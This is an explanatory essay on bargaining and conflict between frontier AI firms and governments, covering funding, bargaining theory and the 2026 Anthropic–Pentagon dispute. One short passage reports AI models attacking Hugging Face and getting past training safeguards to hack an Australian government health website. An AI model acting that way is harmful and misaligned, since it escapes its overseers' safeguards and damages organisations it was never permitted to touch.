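# Cooperation and conflict between AI firms and governments over transformative AI

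## Why private firms lead advanced AI, and what governments want from them

Contracts, laws, safety tests, subsidies and disputes tie the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems to the states in which they operate. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, design and train these systems and decide who may use them. Governments make and enforce the law, control the armed forces and have a duty to protect the public, but they depend on these companies for the most capable systems.

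The relationship matters most for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The most discussed form is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work. *The AI power paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) defines AGI more strictly, as AI that exceeds human performance at any given task. Anthropic told investors in its 2026 prospectus that AI would change every sector of the economy more than industrialization, electricity, semiconductors or the internet did, as Saini and Wang reported in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*. Anthropic made this forecast while seeking to sell shares, and nobody can check it yet.

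A frontier developer is a firm that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. Governance means the norms, rules and institutions that steer how AI is built and used, whether a state, a firm or a third party runs them. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* uses a similarly broad definition that includes norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions. Under these definitions, both a statute and a company's own rule about which customers it will serve count as governance.

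Firms and governments cooperate when they adjust their conduct to each other to reach something both want. The governance researcher Jade Leung describes them as in conflict when their goals diverge and at least one has the resources to hinder the other. Cooperation counts as productive only if it leaves both sides better off than acting alone and does not shift the risk to the public. For example, if a ministry and a firm agree on a quick, shallow safety test, the firm gets its launch date and the ministry gets early access, but the cooperation is not productive because everyone else bears the risk of an accident.

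### How the lead passed to firms

Work on AI began shortly after the first computers of the 1940s. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) describes decades of rising and falling interest before neural networks became much more capable in the early 2010s. Universities and publicly funded laboratories did the leading work for most of that time, often with military research funding in the United States. As late as 2012, a University of Toronto team built the world's best image recognition system by training a network on two consumer graphics cards. Google bought the team's company the next year.

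Computing power then became the main expense. Bremmer and Suleyman estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs grew tenfold every year for a decade, so that a frontier model in 2023 took about five billion times as much as one from ten years earlier. OpenAI's first large language model, in 2018, had 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Outsiders believe that GPT-4, five years later, had over a trillion. By then the leading laboratories were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, far more than an ordinary university grant provides.

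Firms could raise such sums because investors fund them in expectation of future sales, whereas a public laboratory has to ask a legislature for its budget. Anthropic's share sale of November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, and a private placement with chip and cloud companies brought the total to $107.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company has also committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure.

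Demand from paying customers made these promises credible. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, and by September 2026 more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months. Unlike public laboratories, firms can use revenue to buy computing power and build better models, which then bring in more revenue.

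Skilled people moved to private firms for better pay and more computing power. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that the experts the government needs to test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. He proposes recruiting them for temporary "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

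Srivastava and Bullock conclude that the need for data, computing power and elite talent favours the largest technology firms, which can then charge monopoly rents. However, Bremmer and Suleyman point out that three years after OpenAI released GPT-3, open-source teams matched its performance with models less than one-sixtieth of its size. The cost of matching a given capability therefore falls quickly, but firms and governments mostly bargain and quarrel over the newest models, which remain expensive.

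### Spending, revenue and public budgets

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft build much of the computing capacity that AI runs on. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put their combined capital spending plans for 2026 at over $640 billion in January, including an estimate for Microsoft, and at $720–745 billion in July. By the end of October the range was $720–740 billion, after Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because of late deliveries of outside capacity. The spending has begun to strain even these companies. In the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, of $36.4 billion. A year later it was negative $45.2 billion, according to Financial Times figures cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

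The developers' own revenues are smaller and hard to compare. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* was the first to report that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the quarter, when Anthropic took in $16.96 billion. The Russian-language article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. Part of the gap therefore comes from accounting. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the quarter, spending about two dollars for every dollar of revenue, while Anthropic lost $567 million.

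The US government pledged $5 billion in July 2026 to bring AI into government-backed science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The same day, Kratsios told lawmakers that total federal science funding would fall in 2027. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models by agreement with firms, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. A House bill would give it $20 million a year, though the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million.

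CAISI's British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has almost six times its funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The British government promised the institute another £120 million in October 2026, about $161 million at the rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money was part of an AI package of more than £700 million, which the technology trade association techUK broke down in *Budget Bytes*.

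| Item | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion | 2026 | Fitzgerald |
| Anthropic's revenue | $33.24 billion | January–September 2026 | The Tech Portal |
| OpenAI's revenue | about $10 billion | July–September 2026 | The Information |
| US pledge for AI in government-backed science | $5 billion | announced July 2026 | Kovac |
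| British AI package | over £700 million | announced autumn 2026 | techUK |
| Additional money for UK AISI | £120 million | announced October 2026 | Hürriyet Daily News |
| CAISI's budget | $10 million | fiscal 2026 | FedScoop |

The rows are not directly comparable, because capital spending covers data centres that also serve ordinary cloud customers, and the public pledges may run over several years. Still, the American pledge for science is less than 1 percent of what four companies plan to spend in a single year. CAISI and UK AISI do not need to match the firms' spending, since examining a model costs far less than building one, but a testing body whose budget stays flat while the models improve will fall behind. Under the British package, OpenAI and Anthropic are to supply the new biosecurity initiative with up to £200 million in model credits and access, more than the £165 million the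 government is putting in.

### What each side wants and lacks

Governments want advanced AI for their armed forces and public services, and for the economic growth it may bring. They also want security from rivals and protection from accidents. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), for example, ministers promise higher living standards and faster public services, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, says, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas." The Budget also set aside £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

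Such incidents have already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had got past its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

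These aims conflict. A ministry that wants growth and military advantage has reason to rush out a model that another ministry, fearing accidents, has reason to delay. An AI firm in a dispute with "the government" is often dealing with several offices that disagree.

Governments lack expertise, speed and, in the United States, clear legal authority. In the RAND study *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) judge that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of transformative AI in time, because private firms do the frontier research, technical progress outpaces policy and regulation, and the effects fall largely outside direct state control. Their evidence comes from a literature review, interviews and five tabletop exercises, so it is informed judgement rather than measurement. American law partly supports their view. Congress had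 passed no comprehensive AI statute by early 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*, and no frontier developer has a legal duty to heed CAISI, according to Transformer.

Firms want markets first. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which makes new buyers valuable, and a state is both a large buyer and able to control access to buyers abroad. Firms also need chips, sites and large amounts of electricity. Governments decide where advanced chips may go (the United States restricts their export to China) and set the conditions for building data centres. Britain, for example, plans a "Data Centre Covenant" with tests that strategic sites will have to meet, including on their contribution to local communities.

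AI firms find legal certainty harder to get than money. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order to limit AI regulation by individual US states in favour of one national policy. Florida governor Ron DeSantis continued to pursue his own AI "Bill of Rights" and insisted that the state had the right to do so, according to Mondaq's *NIST Expands Federal AI Capacity; Florida Proposes AI Bill Of Rights*. Because no federal statute settles the matter, developers have to plan both for separate state rules and for a single national policy.

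AI firms also risk having their models stolen. A trained model is a file, and Bremmer and Suleyman stress that it is far easier to copy or steal than a physical asset. Meta's first Llama model leaked online within days of its release in 2023. A firm can guard its servers against criminals, but protecting them from a foreign intelligence service requires counter-intelligence, the power to arrest, and some means of retaliation, which only a state has.

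The firms' stated goals go beyond profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and it acknowledges on the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it has a duty to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's benefit. Its founders hold 50.1 percent of the general vote, and a trust without a financial stake elects a majority of the board. On paper, this brings the firm's aims closer to a government's wish for protection from accidents. It also means the firm has its own view of responsible use, which a government may not share.

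### Whether AI firms now hold the power of states

Bremmer, a political scientist, and Suleyman, who led the developer Inflection AI when they wrote, call the emerging order "technopolar" because technology companies wield, in their own domains, the kind of power that once belonged to nation-states. Outside China, they argue, a few firms control what AI models can do, who can use them and where they run. The firms guard their algorithms and computing power closely, so only they understand most of what they are making. Regulation also comes late, as it did in Europe, which took a decade or more to regulate earlier digital platforms. Bremmer and Suleyman therefore expect a handful of businesses to largely determine the course of AI for at least some years, whatever policymakers in Brussels or Washington do. They want companies to attend international summits and sign the agreements. Suleyman's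 own company stood to gain a seat at those summits, which is a reason to test each step of the argument.

Srivastava and Bullock reply that technology companies are not replacing states. They distinguish two meanings of sovereignty. In the first, sovereignty is a status that states reserve for themselves, and governments assert it by regulating AI companies as rivals. In the second, it is the practical ability to govern, for which a state may need a company's systems. A government can pursue both at once, so they expect cooperation and conflict side by side.

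The firms also depend on states. Anthropic is incorporated under Delaware law, and it could not sell shares to the public until its registration with the US Securities and Exchange Commission took effect. Its $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments would have little force without courts to enforce them. Data centres are on a government's territory, draw power from a grid it regulates, and cannot move if relations with it worsen.

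Events in 2026 went against the strongest part of the technopolar claim by showing that the US government can stop a model. Transformer reports that the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT 5.6 before approving it. The claim about knowledge held up better. CAISI appears to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision, which presidential advisers and several business leaders fought over.

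The United States could do this because the developers are American. Other governments can close their own markets, but they have far less power over a firm whose staff, chips and headquarters are elsewhere. In 2024, a French government commission quoted by Srivastava and Bullock warned that weak control of the technology meant "a one-way dependence on other countries". For France, that means depending on the American government as well as on American firms.

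## Bargaining, and why costly conflict still happens

The United States government can block a firm's AI model, but its agencies also want to use what the firm builds. Both sides therefore lose from a fight. The firm loses customers and pays lawyers, while the government loses a system it wanted or waits longer for it. If both can foresee these losses, they should prefer a deal that gives each about as much as the fight would have, without these losses. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states in this position still go to war. In *Paradigm Shift*, Lake and Wan (2025) report that his approach has replaced the older view in widely used textbooks, though the only textbook they cite is Lake's own. In the older view, states fight simply because they expect to gain.

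Fearon wrote about states, which have no court above them, so applying his model to a firm and a government is an analogy. His article lends it some support, because he notes that economists study lawsuits in the same way, by asking why the parties did not settle before trial. Between a firm and a government, "open conflict" can mean a lawsuit, a cancelled contract, a legal order or a refusal to supply.

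### The range of possible deals

Let x, between 0 and 1, be the government's share of a disputed matter, such as control over how the armed forces may use a model. The firm's share is 1 − x. If they fight, the winner takes everything, and the government wins with probability p. Fighting costs the government cG and the firm cF, both greater than zero and measured on the same scale as x.

The government can expect p − cG from a fight, and the firm can expect 1 − p − cF. These are their outside options, meaning what each gets if they reach no agreement. The government will accept any x of at least p − cG. The firm will accept a deal if 1 − x is at least 1 − p − cF, which is the same as saying that x is at most p + cF. Both therefore prefer a deal to a fight when

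p − cG < x < p + cF.

This is the bargaining range, and its width is cG + cF, the total cost of fighting. Suppose p = 0.6, cG = 0.15 and cF = 0.25. A fight is worth 0.45 to the government and 0.15 to the firm, and the remaining 0.40 is lost. Any government share between 0.45 and 0.85 leaves both better off than fighting would. If the government can make a single final offer, it will demand about 0.85. If the firm can, it will concede only about 0.45.

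The costs are measured relative to the stakes. The same legal bill means a smaller cF when a firm's whole business is in dispute than when the dispute is over a minor contract. A firm that cares intensely about an issue therefore has a low cF even if the fight costs a lot of money.

Greater power moves the range without widening it. If p rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the range becomes 0.55 to 0.95, so the government gets better terms. As Lake and Wan put it, power affects who gains more from a settlement, not how likely war is. Higher costs widen the range. With p at 0.6, a threatened penalty that raises cF from 0.25 to 0.35 moves the upper end from 0.85 to 0.95, and all the additional deals favour the government.

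Even a wide bargaining range does not guarantee a deal. Fearon names three possible obstacles: private information, commitment problems and issues that are hard to divide. He finds the third the least convincing.

### Private information and bluffing

Fearon's simplest example has two sides dividing $100. Either can force a fight that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each, so a split of $50 each is better for both. But if both are certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 can give both that much.

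In the firm's dispute with the government, the bargaining range disappears once the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1 + cG + cF, or 1.4 with the numbers above. A government that gives itself a 60 percent chance can still make a deal with a firm that gives itself 70 percent, but not with one that gives itself 85 percent.

Conflict can break out even when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose p = 0.6 and the government does not know how much a fight would hurt the firm. It thinks there is a 70 percent chance that cF is 0.25 and a 30 percent chance that it is only 0.05. Either kind of firm would accept a demand of 0.65. A demand of 0.85 succeeds 70 percent of the time and otherwise starts a fight worth 0.45 to the government, for an average of 0.73. A government that wants the best average result will therefore make the larger demand and accept a 30 percent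 risk of a fight that both sides would regret.

The firm could tell the government that it would lose little from a fight. But a firm with much to lose would say the same, so the government has no reason to believe it. Fearon proves that in this kind of game, announcements that carry no penalty change neither the demand nor the risk of war, provided the side making the demand does not choose it at random. A signal is informative only if it sacrifices or risks enough to deter a bluffer. A firm might turn down a contract it badly wants, or a minister might make a public threat that would be embarrassing to abandon. Such signals can also make a fight more likely by making it harder to back down.

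AI firms have reasons to understate their strength as well as to exaggerate it. If a firm proves its worth by demonstrating an unreleased model's abilities, it may also persuade the government to restrict the model. Fearon describes a similar difficulty before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japan's chief of staff put his country's odds of winning at about even, while Russian leaders were almost certain that Russia would win. Japan could not correct them without revealing plans that depended on attacking first.

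Role-playing exercises provide a little evidence of such behaviour. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), American AI firms usually sided with their government, but the relationship involved much duplicity, and the firms' support often depended on favours such as friendly regulation. This is weak evidence about how real executives and officials would act, because players risk neither their company nor their career.

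### When today's deal will not hold

Ignorance about the other side cannot explain every conflict. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that after a few years of civil war both sides usually know each other's strength, yet they keep fighting. In 1939, Britain became more willing to fight Germany as it learned more about what Hitler wanted. If ignorance were the only cause, better information should have made a settlement easier.

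Powell puts more weight on commitment problems, in which a deal would benefit both sides but both know that one of them will later have reason to break it. Suppose the firm and the government divide the same matter in each of two periods, which they value equally. The government's chance of winning a fight is 0.3 now and will be 0.8 in the second period, perhaps because a new law will take effect. The firm's cost of fighting is 0.1 in either period. A fight now settles both periods, while a later fight settles only the second.

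If the firm fights now, it can expect 0.7 in each of the two periods minus a single cost of 0.1, or 1.3 in total. If it waits, the government can offer it at most 1 (everything) in the first period. In the second period the government will be strong, and if it makes the final offer, it will demand 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, leaving the firm 0.1. Waiting is worth at most 1.1, so the firm fights.

Both sides would do better with a binding deal. A government share of 0.33 in each period would give the firm 1.34 and the government 0.66. If fighting would reduce the government's payoff by 0.15, an early fight would bring it only 0.45. But in the second period the government can get 0.9 instead of 0.33, and the firm knows this from the start.

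The result depends on who makes the later offer. If the firm makes it, the government will accept as little as 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65, and the firm keeps 0.35.

| How they settle the second period | Firm's share in that period | Most the firm can get by waiting | Firm's value of fighting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government makes the final offer | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| They meet in the middle of the range | 0.225 | 1.225 | 1.30 |
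| Firm makes the final offer | 0.35 | 1.35 | 1.30 |

In the last case, the firm can accept waiting, provided the government gives up nearly all of the first period. If the government's cost were below 0.1, even the right to make the later offer would not prevent conflict. This agrees with Powell's general condition, under which bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the surplus that peace would save.

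Fearon's own version has no final period, and the rising side makes every offer. Let p1 and p2 be that side's chance of winning before and after the shift, c the declining side's cost of war, and δ a number between 0 and 1 for how much each side values the next period compared with this one. The declining side attacks if δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)². When δ is close to 1, a small rise in the other side's power is enough, because the cost of a war is small compared with an endless stream of later benefits. The declining side fights because it fears the terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be attacked.

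The same logic can push a government into conflict if it expects a firm to become stronger. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake* explains the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department in roughly this way. It says Anthropic did not object to any of the military's current uses of its models, but officials worried that the company might interfere later. A *Washington Examiner* opinion piece, *Anthropic dispute proves sovereign AI is next economic battleground* (2026), is more sympathetic to the government, which it describes as building national security on a foundation where "the rules can change after the fact". Understanding AI also finds the worry reasonable, but thinks the Pentagon should simply have cancelled the contract and changed supplier.

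Some concessions themselves shift bargaining power to the side that receives them. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. A firm that gives a government a copy of its best model, or lets government engineers work inside the company, may likewise weaken its position in every later negotiation.

A first-mover advantage also narrows the range. With the original costs of 0.15 and 0.25, no deal is stable if the government's chance of prevailing is more than 0.40 higher when it moves first than when the firm does. A dispute over publishing a model's files could involve such an advantage, since no order can recall files that thousands of people have already downloaded.

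Domestic law should ease these problems. Fearon attributes them to the lack of any authority that can enforce agreements between states, but a court can enforce a contract between a firm and a ministry. This protection is incomplete because the government also makes the law. One reason Powell gives for the failure of political bargains is that one Congress cannot bind another.

### Refusals on principle

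A dispute may also seem to allow only two outcomes. For example, a firm either lets its AI model choose human targets without a person's approval or does not. If neither outcome falls inside the bargaining range, the bargaining model appears to predict a fight.

Fearon doubts that many issues are truly indivisible, because the parties can add money, link one issue to another or take turns. A military contract has many terms besides the disputed use, including the price, the duration, the types of system and the degree of human supervision. Powell argues that even when an issue is truly indivisible, there are deals both sides would prefer to fighting. With p = 0.6, they could hold a lottery that gives the government a 60 percent chance of getting everything. The lottery would be worth 0.6 to the government and 0.4 to the firm, compared with 0.45 and 0.15 from fighting. The obstacle is that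 the loser might not accept the result. Binding arbitration has the same weakness if the losing party can still go to court.

Powell's argument is logically sound, but it is hard to imagine a firm drawing lots over autonomous weapons. Fearon's own example is the Spanish succession dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War. The rival candidates could in theory have taken turns as king, but convention made this unworkable. At an AI firm, staff who joined because of a public promise might leave if the firm sold it, and payment would make the breach look worse. In the simulation games, firms often contested autonomous weapons but did the research in secret as part of an exchange with the government. A refusal can therefore be a real limit or an opening bid, and the government may struggle to tell which.

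### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how power shifts between multinational companies and the countries that host their mines and oil wells. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains how his "obsolescing bargain" works. Before a company invests, it can choose among several countries or has skills the host lacks, so the host offers generous terms. Once the company has built a mine, it cannot move it, which gives the host leverage. Local firms may also learn the business. The host then raises taxes, adds conditions or seizes the property.

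In the bargaining model, p rises after the company invests. A company that foresees this can protect itself without starting a fight, by investing less or going elsewhere. The host then loses projects that would have benefited both sides.

Chile nationalised the copper companies Kennecott and Anaconda in 1971. Kennecott had built alliances in Chile and abroad and received nearly full compensation, while Anaconda had no allies in Chile and received nothing. In Canada, foreign oil companies defeated the National Energy Program by enlisting the US government, moving rigs out of the country and cancelling investments. Manufacturers kept more of their bargaining power than mining companies did, especially in high technology, because host governments wanted their next product. The theory failed altogether in Mexico's car industry, where the government was strongest when foreign carmakers wanted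 to enter, and the companies gained power as local suppliers came to depend on them. Eden and colleagues conclude that bargains seldom became obsolete in practice.

Data centres resemble mines more than most technology investments do, because they cannot be moved and are expensive to build. The largest American technology companies are spending about 2 percent of US economic output on computing clusters this year, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026). The early stage of bargaining also fits Vernon's account. According to Brookings' *Turning the data center boom into long-term local prosperity*, states and localities compete to host data centres, often in secretive negotiations, and their fear of missing out weakens their leverage.

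It is less clear that hosts become stronger once data centres are built. In July 2026 New York became the first US state to stop new data centres, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least $85 billion of projects in three years, according to *The Cost of Not Building Data Centers* (Quaglione, 2026). Both mostly affect companies that have not yet built. A host exploiting sunk investment would instead raise taxes or electricity charges on existing centres. Even then, the firm would keep some leverage, because chips age quickly and the site would lose much of its value if the firm stopped replacing them.

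Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres planned in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could place important American assets in a volatile region. Either country could seize a building, but it would still need advanced chips, and Washington controls their export.

Trained models fit the theory poorly. Unlike a mine, a model can be copied to another country, and newer models will soon surpass any that a government seizes. The government would need the firm's staff to make the next one, and they could resign. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by the newsletter writer jhallard, therefore treats tacit knowledge, the know-how that people carry in their heads, as central to the question of coercion.

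In military procurement, the investment at risk may be the government's. The Defense Department had brought Anthropic's Claude into some of its tools and workflows before the two fell out. The administration then gave agencies six months to stop using the company's products, according to Loyola University Chicago's *The Government's Block of Anthropic and the Future of AI Procurement*. Built In's *Why Did the Pentagon Turn on Anthropic?* argues that the government applies this sort of pressure only when it depends on a tool it cannot easily replace. That resembles Mexico's experience with carmakers, in that the buyer has the most leverage before it adopts the product. But the government still had some leverage because it had another supplier. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours, after a few days of talks that its chief executive later called "rushed", according to the legal publication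 Lawfare.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, a government is one decision-maker that bears the full cost of its choices. In practice, the official who starts a fight may gain politically while another agency loses the software. Fearon recognises this possibility but sets it aside. In the original example, suppose the official bears none of the government's cost and expects a political benefit worth 0.3. The lowest share the official will accept rises from 0.45 to 0.9, above the 0.85 that the firm can concede. No deal is possible between the official and the firm, even though the government as a whole would benefit from one.

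Ideology can cause a similar failure. Lake (2010), in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, tested the model against the Iraq War and found that Washington and Baghdad had deluded themselves about each other, that domestic interest groups had contributed to the war, and that private information was not an important obstacle. Officials who see an AI supplier as a political enemy may make the same kind of error. By February 2026 the White House had labelled Anthropic "woke", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026). The University of Oxford's *Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (2026) says the Pentagon could have ended the contract or invited new bids, but chose a much harsher measure. Hostility is one possible reason, though the choice does not prove it.

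Reputation is another explanation. Fearon notes that a state may fight a damaging war to convince others that it will not give way, as some scholars say the United States did in Korea and Vietnam. Similarly, a government that buys from several AI firms may punish one to warn the rest, and a firm may refuse one government because it expects others to make the same demand. The University of Oxford commentary suggests that the Pentagon was trying to rewrite the terms on which all frontier developers deal with the government. It also warns that the attempt may discourage firms from working on defence at all, a harm that a model of a single dispute would leave out.

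Rival firms change the bargaining range. If a second supplier reduces the government's cost of a fight from 0.15 to 0.05, the lowest share the government will accept rises from 0.45 to 0.55. A rival's deal can also show which terms the government would have accepted. Duffy reports in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that OpenAI claimed its agreement with the Pentagon contained every safety term Anthropic had sought and more. If the claim was accurate, the Pentagon could have had a deal with Anthropic on terms it accepted from OpenAI hours later.

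The public has no share in x and bears neither cG nor cF, so a settlement well inside the bargaining range can still shift the risk to the public.

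## Means of pressure, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

How much each side would lose in a fight, and therefore how wide the bargaining range is, depends on what the other side can impose or withhold. American law gives the government more means of pressure than it gives a firm, but the government can seldom use them without losing something itself.

| Side | Means of pressure | Legal basis | Main cost to the side using it |
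|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Refusing to buy, or ending a contract | Procurement law and the contract itself | Loses the product and the work built on it |
| Government | Excluding a supplier as a supply-chain risk | 10 U.S.C. § 3252; Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Disrupts its own contractors; lawsuits |
| Government | Compelling supply | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Needs the cooperation of unwilling staff |
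| Government | Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Foreign buyers turn to other countries' suppliers |
| Government | Investigation | Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 | Staff time, with no certain result |
| Firm | Refusing contract terms | Freedom of contract | Lost sales and possible retaliation |
| Firm | Litigation | Constitution; Administrative Procedure Act | Legal fees, delay and disclosure of internal emails |
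| Firm | Withholding a model | Ownership of the model | Lost sales; may provoke compulsion |
| Firm | Relocation | Company law, within the limits of export controls | Loss of sites, staff and access to chips |
| Firm | Lobbying and public support | Freedom of speech and the right to petition | Money, and a quarrel that is harder to settle quietly |

American courts interfere least with the refusal to buy. When a government acts as a customer, judges give it more room to react to a contractor's speech than when it acts as a sovereign, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains. Rita Lin, the judge who wrote that order in Anthropic's favour, accepted that the Defense Department was free to choose its AI supplier. (The Trump administration calls it the Department of War.)

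A supply-chain-risk designation goes further, because it bars a supplier's products from certain federal contracts even when another company holds the contract. In 2010 Congress was concerned that a globalised technology industry had left military systems open to attack, and it passed what became § 3252 in response. The statute covers national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons. Before using it, the secretary of defense must consult procurement officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress. The 2018 act, known as FASCSA, gives executive agencies a similar power over main contractors and subcontractors, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Once a product is excluded, contractors have to check their own work for it, so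 the supplier can lose private customers too.

The Defense Production Act, by contrast, lets the president require firms to put defence orders ahead of other business. It is much less clear whether the president could use the act to make a developer drop its terms of use or retrain a model.

Export controls can take a model off the market, as happened to Anthropic in 2026. An investigation is milder, but officials can start one without proving anything. In September 2026 an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating AI developers across the industry, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC can demand documents and sworn answers, and responding takes up executives' time even if no case follows. Because the investigation covers the whole industry, it is not evidence that the government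 singled out Anthropic.

A firm can refuse a contract term or hold back its next model, but it has little power over a model it has already delivered. Anthropic gave Lin evidence that it cannot alter or shut down the Claude models on military systems or see what users type into them, and the government did not rebut this. The models do not change by themselves, and to update one, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the department test before anyone uses it. A refusal therefore hurts the government gradually, as newer models elsewhere surpass the ones it has.

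Threatening to relocate gives a frontier developer little leverage, because it depends on American data centres and chips. Lobbying is more promising, because it can change the law before the next dispute. OpenAI supports both federal testing of advanced models and legislation on the highest-risk military uses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

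Anthropic also had public support. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting the company from employees of OpenAI and Google, retired senior officers, 149 former judges, technology trade associations and a group of Catholic theologians. The appeals court in Washington accepted most of these briefs the same day it denied Anthropic's request for emergency relief.

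### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Defense Department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department permitted offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see what the military did with the model.

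In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses for three months with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered more than once to help the department switch suppliers.

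The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February 2026 that it had no interest in either prohibited use, WFMD reported. He ruled out mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The dispute was over who decides how the department can use AI. In the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin writes that the department's position is that it, not a private company, must judge which functions are safe for its AI tools.

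Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered officials, in a memorandum of 9 January 2026, to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. An exception for Anthropic would have given other suppliers a reason to ask for one. Both sides also made their views public. Amodei published a long essay and gave a newspaper interview, while Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

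On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is too important to lose.

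Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company doing business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence.

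Civilian agencies complied quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude that day, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended it the following week, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. But Michael kept negotiating, and wrote to Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal papers, that "we are very close here".

### Two designations and two courts

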